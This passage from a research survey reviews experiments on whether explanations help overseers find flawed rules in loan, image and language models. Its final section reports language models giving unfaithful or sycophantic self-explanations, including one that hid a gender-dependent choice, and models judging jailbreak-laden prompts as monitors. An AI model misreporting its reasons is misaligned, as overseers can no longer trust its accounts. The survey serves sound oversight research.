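Two 2025 studies compared anchors with counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that generates several varied counterfactuals for the same decision. Participants in both studies decided whether to grant loans, and the researchers scored whether they decided correctly, not whether they could predict the model's output.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 179 people, who each judged four loan applications. The model's predictions were right for two applications and wrong for two. Participants decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers told some people that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw predictions from the same model. These are the average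 numbers of correct decisions out of four.

| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Before explanation | After explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | Anchor | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| 63% | Anchor | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 |

With the two accuracy levels combined, people who saw counterfactuals improved by 0.31 decisions, a statistically significant gain, while those who saw anchors hardly improved. Chae and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals help people make better decisions, but they tested each type separately and did not test whether one improvement was larger than the other. The counterfactual groups also started lower. Their combined average rose from 2.07 to 2.38, while the average for anchors rose from 2.33 to 2.38. The best evidence for counterfactuals comes from the people who believed that the model was only 63%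 accurate, because the counterfactual and anchor groups there both started at 2.39.

On average, participants agreed with more than three of the four predictions, although only two were right. Most groups scored little better than 2, the score for agreeing with every prediction.

In the other study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people each judged eight loan applications. Some had no AI assistance, some saw only the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four types of explanation. Counterfactuals seemed to improve participants' accuracy, but the result (p = 0.0149) missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They report no such effect for anchors.

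A follow-up analysis separated cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. Counterfactuals seem to have helped people reject wrong predictions and made almost no difference when the prediction was right, although the paper concludes that they encouraged people to follow correct predictions. In the statistical model for accuracy, counterfactuals have an effect of +0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision, and an adjustment of −0.84 applies when the prediction is correct. If +0.87 is the effect for wrong predictions, as the adjustment implies, the effect for correct ones is only +0.03. Helping people reject wrong predictions would be good news for overseers, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. There was also a lot of room for improvement, since participants overall decided correctly only 15% to 28% of the time on each of the three applications that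 the model got wrong.

DiCE's counterfactuals aren't necessarily minimal. The program is designed to make them differ from one another, and one participant remarked that the explanation included many changes. Any benefit may therefore come from seeing several alternatives at once rather than the smallest change. Showing three alternatives also makes it more likely that one includes a forbidden feature. People who saw an anchor got only one rule, so the comparison was uneven in this respect.

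Neither study asked participants why a prediction was wrong, so better decisions don't show that anyone had noticed a bad rule.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In Chae and colleagues' study, participants rated anchors highest for satisfaction and simplicity and counterfactuals lowest, even though only counterfactuals came with a significant improvement. Participants in the larger loan study also rated counterfactuals the hardest to understand, though the difference was significant only compared with feature weights, not anchors.

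The drink-driving experiment gave the opposite ranking. Its counterfactual group was more satisfied than its causal group, with average scores of 27.8 and 22.8 on the same scale, while people who received no explanation scored 25.9. The causal sentences may have disappointed people because they repeated a fact already on the screen. Even people's preference between the two forms therefore depends heavily on how researchers present them.

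Hase and Bansal tested whether students' ratings of explanations were related to how accurately they predicted a system's output. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and then predicted the output for an altered input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. There could be a small positive relationship, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

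Kaufman and colleagues found that people who thought they understood the model better also tended to do better on the test, but the correlation was only 0.33. Perceived understanding therefore accounted for about 11% of the variation in test performance. An overseer who reports understanding a system may be right, but a manager shouldn't treat the report as a substitute for a test.

Preferences also depend on what people want to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations for how automated homes behave. The participants preferred causal explanations when short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. An overseer with a queue of files to check and a possible fault to find may be in both situations at once.

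The smallest change may also not be what people would choose to show each other. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to alter misclassified images so that a computer would classify them correctly, people made larger, more meaningful changes than the programs did, and their images looked more like typical members of the correct class. Such changes are useful for explaining what a digit should look like, but they could leave out oddities such as the grey edge pixels that revealed which digits were fake.

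### When more trust is a bad result

Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations in the most recent of these experiments, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026). BDI stands for "belief-desire-intention", a design for software agents that choose actions based on what they believe and want. A full explanation lists all the goals, conditions and preferences relevant to an action. A contrastive explanation keeps only those that explain why the agent took that action rather than a particular alternative.

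Suppose a robot picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that the robot wanted kitchen coffee and that Ann, who has coffee in her office, was out. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. This shorter answer is contrastive in the philosophers' sense, but it doesn't give a smallest change to an input. The full explanation resembles a sufficient reason, but the program doesn't check that every part is needed.

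The experiment had 104 participants after exclusions. Each read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. These are the median trust scores on a five-point scale.

| System | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
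| Rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw no explanation were also more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw a full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

When participants saw both a contrastive and a full explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. A mismatched foil may explain one of these results. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation gave the reason it used the spatula rather than tossing the pancake. Participants may not have been wondering about that, and the explanation left out that the pancake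 was ready to be flipped. An overseer who receives an explanation with the wrong foil could also miss the relevant fact.

The experiment didn't ask people to predict what either system would do, so we can't tell whether those who trusted a system more also understood it better. They reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios. Winikoff counts the extra trust as a benefit because the systems in the scenarios were trustworthy. The same effect would be harmful with a faulty system. For example, a correct explanation of why the loan screener approved a sound, unstamped file doesn't mention the stamp, so it could easily make an overseer trust the screener more.

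Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study judged a faulty model that was more likely to recommend loans to men than to women. The better people understood the model, the less they trusted it (the correlation was −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. Ranking the displays by trust alone would have put the clearest ones near the bottom.

In follow-up experiments, the researchers found that trust increased when they made the model fairer, but also when they changed the display so that people perceived less bias in a model that was as biased as before. In the second case, people's measured comprehension remained high. A rise in trust therefore doesn't show that a system has improved. To find out whether an explanation helps overseers, researchers should test it on both a sound system and a faulty one, and check whether trust falls only for the faulty one.

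## Experiments on finding a spurious or biased rule

A person can predict most of a model's outputs and still miss the one bad rule in it. Several research groups have therefore trained a model with a known flaw and asked people to find it. Most of these experiments compared people who saw counterfactuals with people who saw no explanation, or tested different ways of presenting counterfactuals. Nobody seems to have run one with exact sufficient reasons.

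### Biased attributes in artificial animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy, but in a narrow middle range either animal is equally likely. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could gain a little accuracy by using colour. Outside that range, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but the legs were already enough to identify the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

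The researchers trained a neural network that told the animals apart with 96.7% accuracy. To learn what it relied on, they changed one attribute of an image at a time and counted how often the prediction flipped. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%.

Participants watched tutorials and then studied one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the network's score. The counterfactual display altered images step by step, so that the score moved from one animal towards the other. The third display highlighted image regions linked to "concepts" that a program had found inside the network. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who finished, excluding those whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding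 or were copied and pasted. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
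| **All five** | | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and the colour mattered, but they also led more people to say, wrongly, that the background mattered. These three differences were significant, although the researchers had not planned to test the attributes separately.

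The colour bias was hard to find partly because colour only made one answer more likely, while many participants expected a relevant attribute to determine the answer in every case. One person dismissed colour because there were both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, and most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations could both help, since each explains a single decision, and a feature can affect one decision without determining all the others.

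### How faint changes misled people

The false alarms about the background came from the way the program altered the images. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers. The program shifts those numbers in the direction that changes the score, then turns the result back into an image. This procedure doesn't keep irrelevant attributes fixed, so the background changed too, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for shape and 0.440 for colour. In their written answers, 21 people mentioned the background changing. Twelve took this as a sign that the background was relevant, and nine decided the change was too slight to matter.

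A formal contrastive explanation would include only the changes needed to flip the prediction. That would remove most of the faint background changes, but it could also remove the colour change, because moving the legs is often enough to turn a Peeky into a Stretchy. People may have found the colour bias because the display included changes that weren't needed to flip the prediction.

The people who objected to the background also had some basis for doing so, since changing only the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant because changing it moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random. But if an overseer had forbidden any dependence on the background, those 2.6% of decisions would be biased under the formal definition. Whether an objection is a false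 alarm therefore depends on what the overseer has forbidden.

An overseer also faces a harder task than these participants, who were asked about colour by name in the questionnaire and so did not have to think of it themselves.

### When nobody names the flaw

An experiment in *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to an overseer's situation. The researchers trained a model to judge from a road scene whether a car can turn right, and made sure that cars on the left could also affect its answer. Forty volunteers who knew something about deep learning saw 16 scenes with the model's decisions. Half of them also saw a counterfactual image for each scene. All 40 then predicted the model's decisions for 12 new scenes and answered open questions, including whether they had noticed any problem or unexpected behaviour. The questions did not mention the left side of the road.

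| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactuals | 70% | 13 of 20 |
| Decisions only | 52.5% | 0 of 20 |

This is the strongest evidence that counterfactuals can reveal a flaw nobody suspects, and the result favours them much more than the animal experiment did. But they were compared with a weaker baseline. The control group saw only 16 unsorted scenes without scores, while Sixt and colleagues gave their control group a grid designed to make patterns visible. The flaw may also have been easier to spot, since a car that appears or moves is more noticeable than a shift in colour.

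Zemni and colleagues chose scenes so that half of the model's decisions were wrong. Even with eight wrong decisions to look at, nobody in the control group found the flaw, which supports the earlier point that checking outputs is a poor way to find a bad rule. But an overseer who samples ordinary decisions would see far fewer cases where the flaw matters. The experiment also didn't include a model without a flaw, so it can't show how many people would have reported a problem that wasn't there.

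The seven people who missed the flaw had seen the same kind of explanation as the 13 who found it. The researchers conclude that automated tests, which check only whether a counterfactual contains the relevant information, can't show that people will notice it.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't know about. They tested neither sufficient reasons nor contrastive explanations. Their methods were

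- heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output,
- concept scores, which measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and
- training-point rankings, which list the training images that most influenced the output.

The researchers made faulty models by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm the flaw, they added the same signal to new images that a model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class trained with the signal, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. This is a contrastive test, and it was easy to run because the researchers knew which signal to add.

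They then compared explanations using three measures. For heatmaps, each measure is a similarity score between two images. A score above 0.75 means the images look very alike, and a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means they look only slightly alike. These are the ranges for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high score means | Scores |
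| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | The method shows the tag to someone looking for it | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models, both on untagged images | Nothing in the heatmap would alert someone who doesn't know about the tag | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models, both on tagged images | A sound model looks as if it relied on the tag | 0.51 to 0.68 |

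Heatmaps could therefore confirm a suspicion about the tag, but they often marked the tag even when the model ignored it. On untagged images, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps looked different. This difference is little help to an overseer, who has only one model to look at and can't see a tag that isn't in the image. All the heatmap methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

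Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they revealed the tag only when someone defined "hospital tag" as a concept and tested it. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ detectably between faulty and sound models. An overseer who already suspected the tag could get much the same information by removing it from the image and running the model again.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that these measures are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known signals, nearly matching the perfect score of ideal heatmaps. They propose training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. If the classifier does no better than chance, the explanations probably contain no information about the flaw.

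For each of three artificial signals, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the rest. It was right about 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images. It often succeeded even when the image being explained didn't contain the signal. They conclude that explanations often contain information about a flaw that people can't see.

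A program might therefore be able to screen explanations for an overseer. However, this classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same flaw, so the signal was only partly unknown. The bank could not train a classifier this way, because it does not have 70 screeners that are known to rely on the stamp.

### Better detection or more suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. These are the median ratings.

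| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept scores led people to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when people were given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is effective when the signal is unknown.

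The results for the training-point ranking show why an experiment needs a sound model as well as a faulty one. When people were not warned, the ranking lowered their ratings of both models by the same amount. Without the sound model for comparison, the faulty model's drop from 4 to 3 could be mistaken for detection. In Langer and colleagues' terms, the ranking may have changed people's response bias without improving their sensitivity. Heatmaps and concept scores did a little better, since unwarned people rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, but a rating of 3 out of 5 would not stop anyone from using the faulty model.

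Participants' recommendations are also an indirect measure of what they found. In pilot studies for the animal experiment, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may similarly have noticed the signal and not minded it.

Explanations of either form can mislead people about what a model relies on, which is worse than making them suspicious. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 participants. One experiment used a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies and has a bias for people to detect. Participants saw a few training examples, which came with explanations in some groups, and then predicted the classifier's output for new images. Those who saw uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those who saw none.

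### Bias in a rule and bias in the changes it demands

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) tested summaries of counterfactuals for whole groups of people. It distinguishes a biased model from biased recourse. Recourse means the changes a rejected person would have to make to be accepted, and it is biased against a group if the group's rejected members have to make larger changes on average.

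The two biases can point in opposite directions. In one of their models, people need healthcare and also have to meet a second requirement. A man who fails the second requirement has to make two changes and a woman three, so the model is biased against women. But 90% of the rejected women already meet it and lack only healthcare, which takes one change. By contrast, 90% of the rejected men have healthcare and fail the second requirement. If the remaining tenth of each group has the opposite problem, the average is

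- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 changes for women, and
- 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 changes for men.

Recourse is therefore biased against men, even though the rule is harder on women.

The experiment compared GLOBE-CE with an older method, AReS. GLOBE-CE finds a direction of change for each group and shows how far its members have to move in that direction, while AReS lists changes as if-then rules. All 24 participants had a background in AI, and the researchers analysed responses from 16 of them, eight for each method. Participants saw two models, both with biased recourse, and said whether they thought the recourse was biased and why.

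| Model | Method | Said recourse was biased | Described the bias correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree, recourse biased against men | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision tree, recourse biased against men | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Second model, recourse biased against foreign workers | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second model, recourse biased against foreign workers | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

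For the decision tree, a yes-or-no question would have shown no difference between the methods. Only the descriptions showed that the AReS group misunderstood the model. Even with so few people, the difference in descriptions is unlikely to be due to chance. If the method had no effect, all seven correct descriptions would fall in one group only about once in 700 experiments. For the second model, the same calculation gives about once in 13, which is much weaker evidence.

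However, the experiment scored people on recourse, whereas an overseer looking for a forbidden feature needs to know about the rule. Ley and colleagues say that AReS did reveal the bias in the decision tree, so its summary may have been good enough for the overseer even though it did worse in their experiment. Average recourse also depends on who applies. If more women without jobs or property applied next year, the average change women would need to make could rise even if the rule stayed the same. An overseer therefore can't infer from average recourse whether a model treats an equally qualified man and woman differently.

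### Noticing a feature and objecting to it

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 people to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared four styles of explanation. The "sensitivity" style, which describes changes to a person's features that would have changed the prediction, was the closest to a contrastive explanation. None of the four was a sufficient reason.

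The sensitivity style best exposed decisions that depended on race, but only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. Others could read that a different race would have changed the prediction without objecting. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people can't learn what a model should do from an explanation of the model. A low detection rate in an experiment may therefore reflect participants' views on fairness as much as the quality of the explanation. An employer can reduce this problem by telling overseers which features the decision may use.

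### Letting a program do the counting

An overseer may have to read hundreds of explanations before a rare feature turns up. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, describe the same problem with shortcuts in image classifiers, such as using snow to identify huskies or ink marks to identify malignant skin lesions. They propose combining many counterfactuals into a table of how often each feature appears. For the loan screener, an overseer could then find the stamp on one line of the table instead of looking for it in 149 separate explanations.

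Recent automated audits check the model without showing people individual explanations. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers varied the correlation between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken across ten levels. For every test image, a program generated a version with a different view, and the researchers compared the classifier's predictions for the two images. The comparisons showed that classifiers relied on the view, which accuracy measures had missed. Adding such counterfactual images to the training data reduced this reliance without making the classifiers worse at recognising effusion.

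This audit requires someone to suspect the view first. *UNMASK* automatically searches for possible shortcuts in text classifiers, then screens each shortcut before generating any counterfactuals. The screen uses examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the model predicts the usual label on these examples more often than it does when the cue is absent, the program investigates the cue further. The screen would not work on the bank's old files, because every stamped customer in them was sound, so no file pairs the cue with a different label.

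People still have to decide whether a change should matter. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person looks at pairs of original and altered images and chooses which altered ones the classifier should learn from. In most of the experiments, a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation, did this instead. A bank that doesn't know about the stamp can't build such a network, but a loan officer could compare two files that differ only in the stamp and say the decision should be the same for both.

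This works only if the altered input shows what the model relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes true counterfactuals from false ones, which change the decision but reveal nothing about the concepts behind it. It also recommends changing only one concept in each counterfactual, which would have prevented the confusion about the animals' background.

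### A trial that would compare the two forms

Two other recent experiments asked people to find faults, but neither compared sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations. *DEXTER* (2025) used 100 crowd workers and tested, among other things, whether written reports reveal that a classifier is biased. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had 70 people identify what caused an agent's unexpected action, and gave explanations to about half of them. The loan study by Kaufman and colleagues comes closest to testing sufficient reasons, because one group saw anchors, which approximate them. No group in that study saw minimal contrastive explanations.

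A direct comparison could use a loan screener with about a dozen features, few enough for a program to compute exact sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Participants would first learn the bank's intended rule and pass a test on it, so that they know which features are allowed. Everyone would then read the same decisions, but each participant would see them with a sufficient reason, a contrastive explanation, one of each, or no explanation.

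The trial would need at least three screeners. The first would follow the bank's rule. In the second, a stamp would be enough for approval, and in the third, it would matter only in combination with other features. The second and third are both needed because the logic of the two forms of explanation favours contrastive explanations for some rules and sufficient reasons for others. Each participant should see only one screener, since anyone who has found a flaw will look harder for the next one.

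As in the driving experiment, the first question should be open-ended and not mention the stamp. Participants would count as having found the flaw only if they named the stamp and said what it did. A second question could list the features, as Sixt and colleagues did, to see how many people recognise the problem when prompted.

The main result should combine hits and false alarms. If H is the share of people who report a flaw in a faulty screener and F is the share who report one in the sound screener, a standard measure of sensitivity is

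d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal distribution. Suppose one form leads 60% of people to report a flaw in the faulty screener and 40% to report one in the sound screener. Its d′ is about 0.5. Another form with 50% and 10% has a d′ of about 1.3, so it is much better at separating the two screeners even though it catches fewer flaws.

The researchers should also record whether each person's explanations included the stamp, because the overall rates of objection could hide two large differences that cancel out. Suppose participants read explanations of 16 approved files, drawn at random from a set in which all files meet the bank's criteria and one in five is stamped. In the screener where the stamp suffices, every contrastive explanation of a stamped file includes the stamp, so about 97% of people given contrastive explanations would see it at least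 once. If a sufficient reason for a stamped file includes it half the time, about 81% of people given sufficient reasons would see it. But people may recognise {S} as a defect more readily than {A, S}, which is easy to misread. If 75% of those who saw the stamp in a sufficient reason objected to it, and 60% of those who saw it in a contrastive explanation did, the overall rates would be about 61% and 58%.

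The trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65%. Four displays and three screeners make 12 groups, or about 2,000 people. Sixt and colleagues estimated that repeating their study with one explanation and the grid would cost about £1,400. With 80 people in each group, as in their experiment, that is roughly £9 a person, so the trial might cost £18,000 at their prices.

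Crowd workers could show which form is easier to read and use. A smaller follow-up with loan officers would still be worthwhile, because officers who have worked with branch stamps for years may be quicker to see that the stamps shouldn't matter, or may assume there is a good reason for them.

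## When a language model explains its own decision

Suppose the bank replaces its screener with a language model that reads each loan file as text and writes a decision with a reason for it. The model gives the reason in plain English, so no separate program has to compute an explanation. But the reason is itself output from the system that the overseer has to check.

A language model's explanation also lacks the guarantees of the formal definitions. A file in ordinary prose has no fixed list of features, so the model might react to a stamp, a spelling mistake or the order of the paragraphs. The reason it gives may not be minimal, and it may be false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several grounds for doubting such explanations. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that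 answer. Asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. Models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, and people often find the explanations persuasive even when the decision is wrong.

### Two readings of "because"

The explanation "I flagged this because of X" can mean that X was enough for the flag, which resembles a sufficient reason, or that X made the difference, which resembles a contrastive explanation. An overseer can test whether X was enough by keeping X, removing or varying everything else, and checking that the flag stays. To test whether X made the difference, the overseer changes only X and checks that the flag disappears.

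A stated reason can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the language model follows the old screener's rule and names one fact as its reason for approving a file.

| File | Stated reason | Was it enough? | Did it make the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate income, clean record, stamp | the stamp | yes | no |
| Adequate income, clean record, stamp | the clean record | no | no |
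| Adequate income, clean record, no stamp | the clean record | no | yes |
| Adequate income, bad record, stamp | the stamp | yes | yes |

The second row is the worrying one. "Because the record is clean" sounds entirely reasonable, and it is false on both readings.

### What eight models named as their reasons

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested both readings in two tasks, each with 100 synthetic inputs. In one, a model read a client's profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it read a prompt intended for a chatbot and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get round the chatbot's safety rules (a jailbreak). With each decision, the model listed, in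 order, the three features it said had influenced it most.

The researchers then altered the inputs. Write M for the model, x for the original input and y for the original decision. For a feature f, let x₋f be the input with only f changed, and x₊f the input that keeps f and removes the other changeable features. The necessity score PN and the sufficiency score PS are

PN(f) = (number of trials in which M(x₋f) ≠ y) / (number of valid trials)

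PS(f) = (number of trials in which M(x₊f) = y) / (number of valid trials),

with three trials for each altered input. To change a client feature, the researchers replaced it with the most different valid value. To remove the other 17, they marked them as unknown. In the monitoring task, they deleted the risky passages.

These scores only approximate the formal definitions. If changing a feature reliably reverses the decision, that feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. But a sufficiency score of 1 shows only that the decision stayed the same in one masked input, while a sufficient reason has to hold whatever values the other features take. Both scores also test one feature at a time, so they would not show that an adequate income and a clean record are enough together.

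| Result, averaged over the eight models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt-risk monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses in which an uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

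A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated order always matched the measured one, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. With three features, swapping two adjacent ones lowers a perfect score to 0.5, so averages around 0.35 mean that the order is often wrong but better than random. Results varied widely between models. For necessity in the monitoring task, the correlation was 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The eight models tested include GPT-5.4 four times, with different amounts of reasoning, so only five are distinct.

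The lower omission rates for monitoring don't show that models explained themselves better there, because a model that names all three risky passages in a prompt with only three has nothing left to omit. The advisor figures also look worse than they are. The three cited features had an average necessity score of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three strongest uncited features, which the researchers picked afterwards from the other 15. Models usually named features that mattered but left out others that mattered about as much.

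For an overseer, the absolute scores may be more useful than the rankings. In the advisor task, changing a cited feature changed the recommendation 58% of the time on average, but keeping only that feature preserved it 26% of the time. A cited feature was therefore much more likely to make a difference to the recommendation than to be enough to produce it.

The necessity scores for monitoring warrant more caution. In a check on two of the models, the researchers replaced a risky passage with another from the same risk category. The rating still changed about 31% of the time, whether the model had ranked that category first, second or third. Since even a one-point change counts, part of the necessity score reflects the wording of a passage rather than the kind of risk it poses.

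The two scores often ranked the cited features differently. Across models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for monitoring. The instructions may have made the task harder for the models. Each model had to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature alone would determine it, but then give a single ranking, which can't match both scores when they rank the features differently.

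Pawar and colleagues also found that models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. An overseer who counted citations would misjudge what most affects the monitor's ratings. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. The share of advisor responses that omitted a feature with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most, though the order of the cited features did not improve steadily.

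The models had to choose their reasons from a fixed list of feature names. When they could use their own words, about 93% of the stated reasons changed between repeated runs on the same advisor input, compared with 24% for fixed names. The first figure is higher partly because paraphrases counted as changes. The list makes testing possible, but if it omits a feature such as a branch stamp, the model can't name that feature. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether anyone would have noticed a bad rule from these explanations.

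### Predicting a model from its own explanation

An explanation that gets some details wrong could still help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A person or a model saw a question, a language model's answer to it, and an altered version of the question, then predicted how the language model would answer the altered version. They made the prediction first without the language model's explanation and then with it. The explanation was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

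| Who made the prediction | Gain from step-by-step reasoning | Gain from justification afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model judge | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model judge | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| 28 people | 2.0 points for both types combined | |

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each round, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is bad for oversight because people became much more confident in their predictions without becoming much more accurate.

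Explanations helped people most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. They could also mislead. One participant read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and gave up a correct prediction. The model judges are not a good substitute for people here, since they matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

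Most larger studies nevertheless use model judges. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly taken from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the answers. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved:

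(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the result would be 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about their decisions. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

One of these failures involved a feature that many people would forbid a model to use. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Under its stated principle, it should have let the car continue both times, but its choice depended on gender, which its explanation did not mention. Such cases were not typical. In the income task, misleading explanations became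 more common when the researchers changed a person's education or occupation, but not when they changed race, sex or age.

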